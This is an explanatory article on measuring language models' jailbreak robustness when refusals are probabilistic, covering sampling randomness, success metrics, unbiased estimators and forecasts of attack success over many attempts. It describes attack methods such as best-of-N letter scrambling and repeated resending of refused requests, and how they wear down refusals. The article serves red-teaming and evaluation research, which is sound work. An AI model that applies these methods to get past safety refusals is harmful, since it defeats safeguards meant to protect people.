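# Measuring jailbreak robustness when models refuse only some of the time

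## What does it mean to say that a model refuses with some probability?

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is a successful attempt to get that help anyway, or the technique used to get it. Jailbreak robustness is the degree to which a model keeps refusing when someone tries to jailbreak it. A model doesn't always treat the same request the same way, so the obvious way to measure robustness, sending the model a list of harmful requests and counting the refusals, doesn't work well.

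A model can refuse a request in some runs and comply in others. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate pseudo-scientific claims, contains a small example. GPT-5.1 Chat, an OpenAI model, refused to score one contested statement about human genetics in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a repeat of the test. Claude Opus 4.1, from Anthropic, refused the same task in all 15 runs on its website and in none through its programming interface. Answering posed no danger here, but the example shows why GPT-5.1 Chat's behavior on this task has to be described with a probability instead of a yes or no. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of that probability. With 6 refusals in 20, the 95% interval is about 0.15 to 0.52, so the drop to 3 may be due to chance.

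A request is one harmful task in a test set, however the tester words it. The target model is the model whose refusals are being tested. An attempt is one prompt to the target model and the model's one response. A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, reads the response and decides whether it counts as a jailbreak. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds, for a fixed attack, target model and judge.

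### How a response comes about

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out the steps. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score z for every token in its vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

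P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. T is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, four candidate tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the top candidate has a probability of 0.637. At T = 0.5 that rises to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453 while the other three become more likely. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, which is known as greedy decoding.

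The first few sampled tokens matter most for refusals. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that a chat model that answers without reasoning first has to start either refusing or complying with its first token. As a simplified example, suppose that at T = 1 the model opens with an apology with probability 0.98 or an agreement with probability 0.02, and that the rest of the response follows from the opening. Then p is 0.02, and the odds of refusal are 49 to 1. Changing the sampling settings changes p even though the model's training stays the same. Halving the temperature squares the odds, so p drops to about 0.0004, while doubling it takes their square root, so p rises to 0.125. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to some total probability, say 0.95. Here the apology alone passes that threshold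 at T = 1, so p would be exactly zero.

In real models, the split between refusing and complying does seem to happen early in the response. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) paired harmful requests that a model had refused with jailbreak versions of them that had worked. The two responses began with the same word in only 102 of 1,018 pairs for a Llama model and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2. These results are consistent with an early split but don't prove it, since two compliant responses to different prompts can also begin differently. For a few jailbreak methods, the first words often matched.

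Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and that chain largely determines whether they refuse. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some harmful and some borderline. For each prompt, a model generated five chains of thought, and for each chain, five final responses. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much real help it contained. Scores varied far less among responses that shared a chain of thought than among responses that shared only a prompt. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation of the scores within a single chain was 0.003, so the outcome was almost fixed once the model had written its reasoning.

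The same researchers then picked prompts where the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought, and had the models regenerate everything after the first sentence, the second, and so on. In a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scores often varied far less once the first sentence was fixed. For one prompt, two opening sentences that differed by a few words and meant nearly the same thing led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation shrank more gradually. These are hand-picked extremes, but they show that a few random draws among near-synonyms can change whether the model refuses.

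### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

In principle, testing at temperature zero should avoid the problem, because without random sampling the same prompt would always produce the same response.

In practice, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of a long list depends very slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to server load. A server processes many users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, which slightly changes the tokens' scores. When two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may then be completely different. The company sent one harmless question to a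 large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 continued with one token and 8 with another.

The variation can be eliminated. When Thinking Machines Lab forced the additions into a fixed order, all 1,000 responses matched, but a test job that had taken 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, which is still large for repeatability that few customers ask for. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes output at temperature zero as depending on the batch, in both hosted and offline use.

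These differences may matter less for refusals, because a response that diverges at token 103 has usually refused or complied long before. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated greedy runs on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 12% to 58% of the responses were identical, but the verdict (refusal or not) changed on just 1.0% to 4.3% of the items. Temperature zero therefore removes much of the randomness in refusals, but not all of it. Tests at temperature zero also tell us less about ordinary use, since the public mostly uses these models at higher temperatures.

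### Three sources of chance

If a tester could fix the prompt, the random seed, the settings and the order of every floating-point addition, the model would give the same response every time. With a judge that always gave the same verdict on the same response, the refusal probability p could then only be 0 or 1. Values in between come from whatever the tester lets vary, which may be the wording of the prompt, the sampling of the response, or the judge's verdict.

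Wording matters because many attacks change it on every attempt. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, writes p with two subscripts, one for the request and one for the wording, so that only the draw of the response is random. The p of the request is then the average over all the wordings the attack might produce. That average can be 0.5 because half the wordings always work and the rest never do, or because every wording works half the time. Resending a failed prompt unchanged never works in the first case, but works half the time in the second.

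*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested how wording affects refusal by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 reworded versions of each of a set of normally refused prompts. The model complied fully with 3.38% of the rewordings, but 27.7% of the original prompts had at least one version that got past refusal. If every version of every prompt had the same 3.38% chance, about 58% of the prompts would have had at least one version that got past refusal, so the failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. The model refused every version of the median prompt, and it never complied, even partially, with any version of a request for working malware.

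The judge also adds randomness, since a language model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same response. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore sets the number of repeats separately for generating responses and for judging them. A tester who repeats only whole attempts can't separate the judge's variation from the model's.

### How often refusals actually vary

The most direct evidence comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which used 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with no attack added. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds, at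 the lowest and highest temperatures. The shares at 0.3 and 0.7 fell in between, except that Qwen 3 8B peaked at 0.7, with 18.6%.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |

Larsen also computed a Safety Stability Index for each request, which is the share of its 20 responses that carry the most common label. A request counts as unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning that fewer than 16 responses share a label. Between 6.7% and 12.0% of requests were unstable, depending on the model. Between 72% and 82% got the same label all 20 times, for an index of 1.0.

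Many flips in this study are between refusal and partial compliance, so a flip isn't always a jailbreak. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests that flipped over all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. The requests whose outcomes varied most were mostly about copyrighted text, where it's debatable whether complying does any harm. On the other hand, five runs are too few to reliably detect small probabilities. A request with p = 0.05 has a 77% chance of no successes in five attempts, so it would usually appear stable in the table.

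Like these small models, current large commercial models refuse partly by chance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports data from August 2026 on six commercial models. Jordan sent each model 7,664 prompts once, then took the prompts that the model had refused, left out the clearly harmful ones, and sent each of the rest four more times. Of the 4,518 resulting pairs of prompt and model, roughly 400 (9%) produced a mixture of refusals and other replies. The number of such prompts per model ranged from 9 to 144. The 9% figure isn't a jailbreak rate, because the clearly harmful prompts were left out.

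Variation looks larger when someone is attacking the model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and had 20 open models respond to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts ten times, at temperature 0.6. A judge scored every response from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful). For each prompt, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Most prompts had no gap, but about a quarter had a gap of 0.75 or more. Nearly one in five had a gap of 1, meaning that the same prompt sent to the same model both failed completely and succeeded completely within ten tries. Inconsistent judging will explain some of this variation, but it is unlikely to explain a swing across the whole scale on its own.

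### Two groups behind one average

The same pattern keeps appearing, with the outcome practically certain for most requests and uncertain for a minority. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) found this pattern along a scale of harmfulness, where models refused 0.3% of requests at the third level and 57% at the fourth. Claude models treated paraphrases of the same request consistently 87–89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 75% of the time.

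An average over requests hides how much p, the chance that the model answers on a single attempt, varies between them. Suppose p averages 0.10 over 100 requests. It could be 0.10 for every request, or the model could always refuse 90 and always answer the other 10, or it could always refuse 80 and answer each of the other 20 half the time. A test that makes one attempt per request will report an attack success rate (the share of requests on which the attack succeeds) of about 10% in each case. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts at every request, the model will answer about 65 of the 100 requests at least once in the first case, 10 in the second, and about 20 in the third.

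A model tested on 876 requests has 876 values of p. Its developer will want to publish one number, so they must decide which summary of those values to call robustness.

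## What does each success metric count?

Testers usually summarize a model's per-attempt success probabilities in one of three ways. In each case, they calculate a value for every request i from its probability, p_i, and average those values over the test set.

| Metric | Value for request i | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-attempt success rate | p_i | How often does an ordinary try work? |
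| Any-success rate (ASR@k) | 1 − (1 − p_i)^k | Does an attacker who makes k attempts get through at least once? |
| Every-time success rate | p_i^k | Can an attacker rely on the jailbreak k times running? |

The formulas assume that attempts at the same request are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. All k succeed with probability p^k. When k is 1, all three metrics equal p.

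Researchers who test models on programming or office tasks call the any-success metric pass@k and the every-time metric pass^k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, apply the any-success formula to both math problems and jailbreaks. They prefer to read the result as the average probability of at least one success in k attempts. Reading it as the share of requests that an attacker can break in k attempts suggests that each request either can or can't be broken in that many attempts, but for many requests the outcome depends on chance.

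### Two models with the same per-attempt rate

Suppose Model A has p = 2% on each of 100 requests, while Model B has p = 100% on two of those requests and 0% on the other 98.

| Metric | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-attempt success rate | 2% | 2% |
| ASR@10 | 18% | 2% |
| ASR@100 | 87% | 2% |
| Every-time success rate, k = 2 | 0.04% | 2% |
| Every-time success rate, k = 10 | practically zero | 2% |

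If a tester makes 100 attempts at every request, about 200 of the 10,000 attempts on each model succeed. On Model A those successes are spread over about 87 requests, while on Model B they all fall on the same two. In a test with one attempt per request, Model B gives exactly two successes every time, and Model A also gives exactly two in 27% of runs.

Which model is safer depends on what people ask for and how hard they try. Model B always refuses 98 of the requests, while Model A answers each of them after 50 attempts on average. But Model B answers the other two for everybody on the first try, including people who would never ask twice. Its developer also has an easier job, because the same two failures show up every time anyone runs the test.

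### Estimating the metrics from stored attempts

Testers don't know p, but for each request they have n stored attempts, of which c succeeded. They can estimate the per-attempt rate by averaging c/n across requests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study of how much agents' benchmark scores vary between runs, criticizes the many papers that report only this figure, often from a single run.

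The obvious way to estimate ASR@k is to make k attempts at each request and check whether any succeeded. This gives the right answer on average, which statisticians call being unbiased, but it is noisy, since each request contributes only a zero or a one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had the same problem with Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. They counted a programming problem as solved if any of k programs passed its tests. Their solution was to generate more programs than k (200 per problem, for k up to 100) and use this formula for each problem:

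1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the share of sets of k stored attempts that contain no success. Each set has k different, independent attempts, so the chance that it contains no success is (1 − p)^k. The fraction averages over all the sets, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k, and the estimator is unbiased. It is also less noisy, because it uses every stored attempt in many combinations.

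With 10 attempts, 2 successes and k = 5, there are 252 possible sets of five, and 56 of them contain no success. The estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78.

Substituting c/n for p in the formula for ASR@k gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67, in this example. This is equivalent to drawing k attempts from the stored ones with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn several times, whereas a real attacker makes a new attempt each time.

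A smaller case shows that the shortcut is wrong on average. For a request with p = 0.5, two stored attempts and k = 2, the true ASR@2 is 0.75 and the true every-time rate is 0.25.

| Successes seen | Probability | ASR@2, exact | ASR@2, shortcut | Every-time, exact | Every-time, shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
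| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The exact estimator for the every-time rate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of sets of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer service agents. As the table shows, the shortcut makes ASR@k too low and the every-time rate too high.

Collecting more attempts per request reduces the bias, but slowly. Chen and colleagues found that the gap in pass@k doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k. For Model A, whose true ASR@100 is 87%, the shortcut gives 72% on average from 100 stored attempts per request and 84% from 500. A developer who used the shortcut would therefore make the model look more robust by running fewer attempts.

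### When there are fewer stored attempts than k

The exact estimator requires n to be at least k, because a tester can't choose 100 different attempts from a pool of 10. When n is smaller than k, no unbiased estimator exists. The expected value of anything calculated from c is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^k has degree k, so the two can't be equal for every p.

Ten attempts per request still give partial information about ASR@100. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, without assumptions about how p varies, n stored attempts per request generally determine only a range for ASR@k when k is larger than n. A simple version of the range uses q, the probability that a randomly chosen test request has no success in n attempts. The probability that it has none in k attempts then lies between q^(k/n) and q.

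For Model A, q is 0.82 at ten attempts, so this calculation puts ASR@100 between 18% and 87%. The top of the range is correct for Model A, because all its requests have the same p. The bottom would be correct for a model that always answers 18% of requests and never answers the rest. Counting the successes on each request can narrow the range. Most of the requests that Model A answers at least once will have only one success in ten attempts, which rules out a model that always answers them. In a real test, q is an estimate, which widens the range.

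### Averaging in the right order

Some testers make a different mistake with the same formulas by averaging p over all requests and then calculating ASR@k from that average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, warn that this generally gives a different quantity. Both models above have an average p of 2%, so both would get an ASR@100 of 87%, which is right for Model A but 85 percentage points too high for Model B. When p varies between requests, this mistake makes ASR@k too high and the every-time rate too low for any k above 1. The c/n shortcut causes the opposite errors, so a tester who makes both mistakes can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

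The difference can be large. In τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task, it would have completed about 2% of them in all eight of eight attempts. Yao and colleagues estimated the rate task by task and got about 25%, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

The spread of p also affects how far a tester can trust the per-attempt rate. Milletarì and Kundu treat the requests as a random sample from some larger population and write the variance of the estimated rate as

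(τ² + average of p(1 − p)/n) / M

where M is the number of requests and τ² is the variance of p across them. Making more attempts per request reduces only the second term. With 100 attempts at each of 100 requests, the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points for Model A and 1.4 for Model B. Another sample of 100 requests might easily have contained none that Model B answers, or four. A tester who treated all 10,000 attempts as independent evidence would report 0.14 for both models. If the developer cares only about these exact 100 requests, τ² drops out and the score for Model B has no sampling error at all.

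### The case for the per-attempt rate

The per-attempt rate is the best metric for estimating how many harmful answers a model will give. If a million people each send one harmful request, and their requests resemble the test set, Model A and Model B will each give about 20,000 harmful answers. The metric also doesn't require choosing a k, so two testers who use the same requests, attack and judge are at least estimating the same quantity.

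The per-attempt rate's weakness is that it doesn't measure how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of temperature and other sampling settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each combination. The per-attempt rate stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose with temperature.

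The distribution of p explains the difference. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests, while more of the requests where p was practically zero gained a small chance of success. These changes roughly canceled out in the average, but they don't for someone making 49 attempts. Raising p from 0 to 0.03 increases the chance of at least one success from zero to 78%, whereas lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 makes practically no difference. A developer who looked only at the per-attempt rate would have concluded that temperature hardly mattered.

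### The case for any-success

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* that ASR@k at large k measures risk more faithfully than the per-attempt rate. Attackers can automate thousands of attempts and stop when one works, and the attack that looks strongest on one attempt may not be the strongest over many. The argument is most convincing when the information itself is dangerous, because someone who has obtained working instructions for a weapon doesn't need the model to repeat them.

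An any-success rate is meaningless without its k because it depends so heavily on k. If every p is above zero, however small, ASR@k approaches 100% as k grows. Model A reaches 18% at 10 attempts, 87% at 100 and more than 99.99% at 500. A model that samples from its full softmax distribution gives every possible response at least a tiny probability, so its p is never zero and its ASR@k will approach 100% on any set of requests.

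Researchers have compared success rates measured with very different numbers of attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported success rates against Llama 2 13B of 89% for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one. For the new method, a scoring model picked the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the attack counted as a success if that response was a successful jailbreak. The older method got one response per request. With 392 attempts, even a request that has a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

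Repeating a plain request can succeed about as often as using a sophisticated jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which also counted any success in about 50 tries, reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The 83% is also too high as a measure of danger, because many of the 160 requests weren't really harmful. For example, only one of the ten requests about political activities asked for something that clearly broke OpenAI's usage policy.

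More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests gave a success rate of 100% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and 50% when the judge was a Qwen3 model.

### The case for the every-time rate

Yao and colleagues proposed the every-time metric because a company needs a customer service agent to handle the same task correctly for every customer. *The Great Pretender* makes a similar argument about jailbreaks. If one success is enough, a prompt that works once in ten tries counts the same as one that works ten times in ten. (The metric proposed there, CAS, can also apply the all-k rule to repeated verdicts from the judge.)

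Some attackers do need reliability. Someone who sells access to a jailbroken model needs it to work for each customer, and someone running an automated job with ten steps may lose the whole job to one refusal. Developers can also use the every-time rate to find the requests that a model answers consistently, which are the easiest failures to reproduce and study.

The every-time rate is a strict standard for customer service, where success is the good outcome, but a lenient one for safety, where it means the attack worked. An equally strict standard for refusals is how often the model refuses all k attempts. For one request that probability is (1 − p)^k, so the average over requests is 1 − ASR@k. Model A's every-time success rate is practically zero at k = 10, but the model refuses all 10 attempts on only 82% of requests, and all of 100 attempts on only 13%.

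Training can change the every-time rate a lot while barely changing the any-success rate. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27B, before and after further training by reinforcement learning. They used the 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with 20 attempts at each. The per-attempt rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support, and the estimated every-time rate rose too. But the share of tasks that the model completed at least once in 20 attempts hardly changed, which suggests that the training mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do some of the time.

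Safety training could have the same kind of effect on refusals. If it lowered p from 0.9 to 0.3 on every request in a test set, the every-time rate at k = 10 would fall from 35% to less than 0.001%, and the per-attempt rate would fall by two thirds. An attacker who made 20 attempts at a request would still succeed at least once 99.9% of the time.

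## How does the chance of a jailbreak grow with the number of attempts?

ASR@k can only rise as k grows. How fast it rises matters because an attacker may make thousands of attempts, while a tester with hundreds of requests and several models to get through may only be able to afford 100 attempts at each request. To estimate the success rate at 1,000 attempts, the tester has to extend the curve beyond the data, which requires some idea of its shape. Researchers have proposed several shapes since 2024 and don't agree on which is right. (Most of them write N for the number of attempts, so their ASR@N is ASR@k under another name.)

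### A straight line on a logarithmic graph

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 HarmBench requests. Their method, best-of-N sampling, randomly changes the request's letters and capitalization on each attempt and stops as soon as one version works. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, a single unaltered attempt worked on 0.6% of the requests, while best-of-N sampling worked on 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

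For most of the models they tested, the success rate roughly followed the curve

−log ASR@N = a N^(−b)

where a and b are constants for each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log ASR by the same factor, 10^(−b). The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a b of about 0.28. If the line continued, a million attempts would break about 93% of the requests.

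Hughes and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000. For text prompts, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended up with high success rates, and GPT-4o's measured success rate rose slightly faster than the fitted curve. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened out as an artifact of how successes were judged. The attack on a request stopped when the automated judge reported a success. Human graders later overruled some of those verdicts, and those requests counted as failures even though the attack on them had stopped early.

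### Why the average follows a power law

Independent attempts at a single request shouldn't produce a power law. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is 0.99^N, which is 37% after 100 attempts and about 0.004% after 1,000. This decline is exponential, so it is eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed the best-of-N data and found that the failure rate for each request did fall exponentially, and that only the average over requests followed a power law.

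Their explanation is that a small fraction of requests have a p extremely close to zero, which slows the average down. Suppose a test set has 160 requests. On 80 of them p is 0.1, on 40 it is 0.01, on 20 it is 0.001, on 10 it is 0.0001, on 5 it is 0.00001, and on the last 5 it is 0.000001. A request is unbroken until an attempt at it succeeds.

| Attempts at each request | Requests still unbroken, on average |
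| --- | --- |
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 26 |
| 10,000 | 13 |

The number of requests not yet jailbroken halves with every tenfold increase in attempts. Within each group of requests, the number falls exponentially, but by the time one group is nearly gone, most of the remaining requests belong to smaller groups that are much harder to jailbreak. The overall decline is a power law with an exponent of 0.30, because 10^(−0.30) is about 0.5.

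Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), then −log ASR@N falls as N^(−b) when N is large. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b can only come from a density of that form. When b is smaller, more requests have p very close to zero, and the average success rate climbs more slowly.

The theorem also explains one exception in the original data. Against Llama 3 8B, best-of-N sampling succeeded faster than any power law would predict. It broke every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

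It is less clear why p has this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks with a wide range of difficulty, and that researchers may be more likely to notice and report a neat power law than a messy curve. If the designers' choices are part of the cause, the exponent depends on the test set as well as the model.

### A formula from the beta-binomial model

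Feng and colleagues turned the explanation into a forecasting method, SABER, by assuming a particular shape for the heterogeneity, meaning the spread of p across requests. In their beta-binomial model, p varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, and attempts at the same request are independent given its p. The Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1 and has the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

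where B(α, β), the Beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average p is α/(α + β). Near zero the density is proportional to p^(α−1), which is the form the power-law theorem needs, with α in the role of b.

Averaging (1 − p)^N, the chance that a request is still unbroken after N attempts, over all requests gives

1 − ASR@N = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

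The integral is easy because multiplying f(p) by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p), which leaves another Beta function. Written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole, the result is

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

For large N the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, which makes the average p 0.4/4.4, or 9%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is 0.158, so about 27% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and ASR@100 is about 73%. The last column of the table shows the results if every request had the average p.

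| Attempts | Approximate formula | Exact formula | If p were 9.1% for every request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below zero | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.3% | 89.4% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | 95.8% | practically 100% |

The approximation is useless for one attempt and poor for ten. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 removes most of the error at ten attempts and above. If all requests were equally hard, an attacker would need about 24 attempts per request to reach the success rate that takes 1,000 in the beta-binomial case, where difficulty varies.

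The model also explains why progress slows down. Each request's p stays the same, but easy requests tend to succeed early, so each failure is evidence that the request is hard. After j failures in a row, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α/(α + β + j). In this example, the chance is 9% on the first attempt, 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

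To use the formula, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes, and finds the α and β under which those counts are most likely. The fit allows for the possibility that a request with no successes still has a small p. If p is 0.001, for example, 100 attempts will usually produce no successes. The c/n shortcut sets p to zero for these requests and so treats them as unbreakable at any number of attempts.

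Feng and colleagues simulated 159 requests from the example distribution and found that 50 attempts per request gave nearly as good an estimate of α and β as 1,000. When they fixed the total at 10,000 attempts, they estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. So adding requests is usually better than adding attempts per request. Testers using a fixed benchmark often can't add requests, because the benchmark has a limited number.

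For the forecast itself, they mostly use what they call the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

The forecast starts from the measured share of requests still unbroken after n attempts and shrinks that share at the rate given by α. The parameter β cancels out. Because the curve has to pass through a measured point, the forecast is also less affected if the true distribution isn't quite a Beta. If 26.4% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast is that 89.5% will be broken after 1,000 attempts. With an estimate of 0.3 for α, the forecast would be 86.8%.

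They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, using 159 HarmBench requests and three attacks: the random text changes from best-of-N jailbreaking, ADV-LLM (a model trained to write text to add to the request) and Jailbreak-R1 (a reasoning model trained to rewrite the request). Two judges scored every response, one a classifier released with HarmBench and the other GPT-4.1-mini with grading instructions. For each of the 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge, they made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true curve, then drew 100 of those attempts at random and predicted ASR@1,000 from them alone.

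The anchored forecast had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. When random text changes were used against GPT-4.1-mini and scored by the HarmBench judge, the true rate was 92.6%, the anchored forecast 89.4% and the shortcut 77.2%. The 1.66-point average slightly overstates the anchored forecast's accuracy, because in three of the 12 combinations the true rate was above 99%, which left little room for error. Its largest error was about six points (82.5% against a true 88.6%), and it was too low in nine of the 12 combinations. The shortcut was never closer than the anchored forecast, and it was off by more than ten points in eight combinations.

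The observed counts were statistically consistent with the Beta assumption in nine of the 12 combinations. The other three tended to have too many requests on which the attack almost never or almost always worked, and the six-point miss came from one of them. Feng and colleagues used a single benchmark and no frontier models, and they describe the fitted α and β as properties of one test set under one combination of attack, target model and judge.

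Differences in α can make the attack that is stronger on one attempt weaker over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench judge, ADV-LLM looked much stronger than random text changes on one attempt, with an average p of about 27% in the fitted distribution, compared with 15% for the text changes. By 15 attempts the text changes were ahead, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for the text changes.

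The anchored estimator also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts it takes to reach a target success rate τ:

N ≈ n × [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Suppose an attack has broken 73% of requests after 100 attempts. It needs about 6,800 attempts to reach 95% if α is 0.4, but about 820 if α is 0.8, so a larger α means faster growth. Feng and colleagues write the opposite in their comment on this formula, which must be a slip. They report three tests of the formula with a 95% target and 200 observed attempts per request. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These tests are easier than the one for ASR@1,000 because the true numbers are all less than two and a half times the number of attempts already observed.

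Under a Beta distribution every request breaks eventually, because no request has a p of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues extend the model so that some fraction of requests can't be broken at all, and ASR@N levels off below 100%. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* also fits a curve that levels off, a saturating exponential, but plots it against the attacker's computation instead of the number of attempts. This makes it easier to compare very different attacks, such as those that optimize a prompt step by step and those that sample many prompts. But the fitted constants can't be converted into an α without knowing how much computation each attempt used.

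### Does growth turn exponential?

With a fixed exponent, jailbreaking the last few percent of requests takes a huge number of attempts. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, raising the share of requests jailbroken from 95% to 99% increases the attempts needed per request from about 6,600 to about 370,000. Two papers from 2026 report the success rate growing faster than this at large N, but they disagree about the reason.

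Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled responses from Llama and OLMo models with and without attack text added to the request. (They call the added text a prompt injection, a term that more often means an attack hidden in material that an AI agent reads.) The attack text came from two automated methods, GCG and AutoDAN, and a Mistral-7B model was the judge. Without an attack, the unbroken share fell as a power law. With a strong enough attack, it fell as

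1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−ν) e^(−μN)
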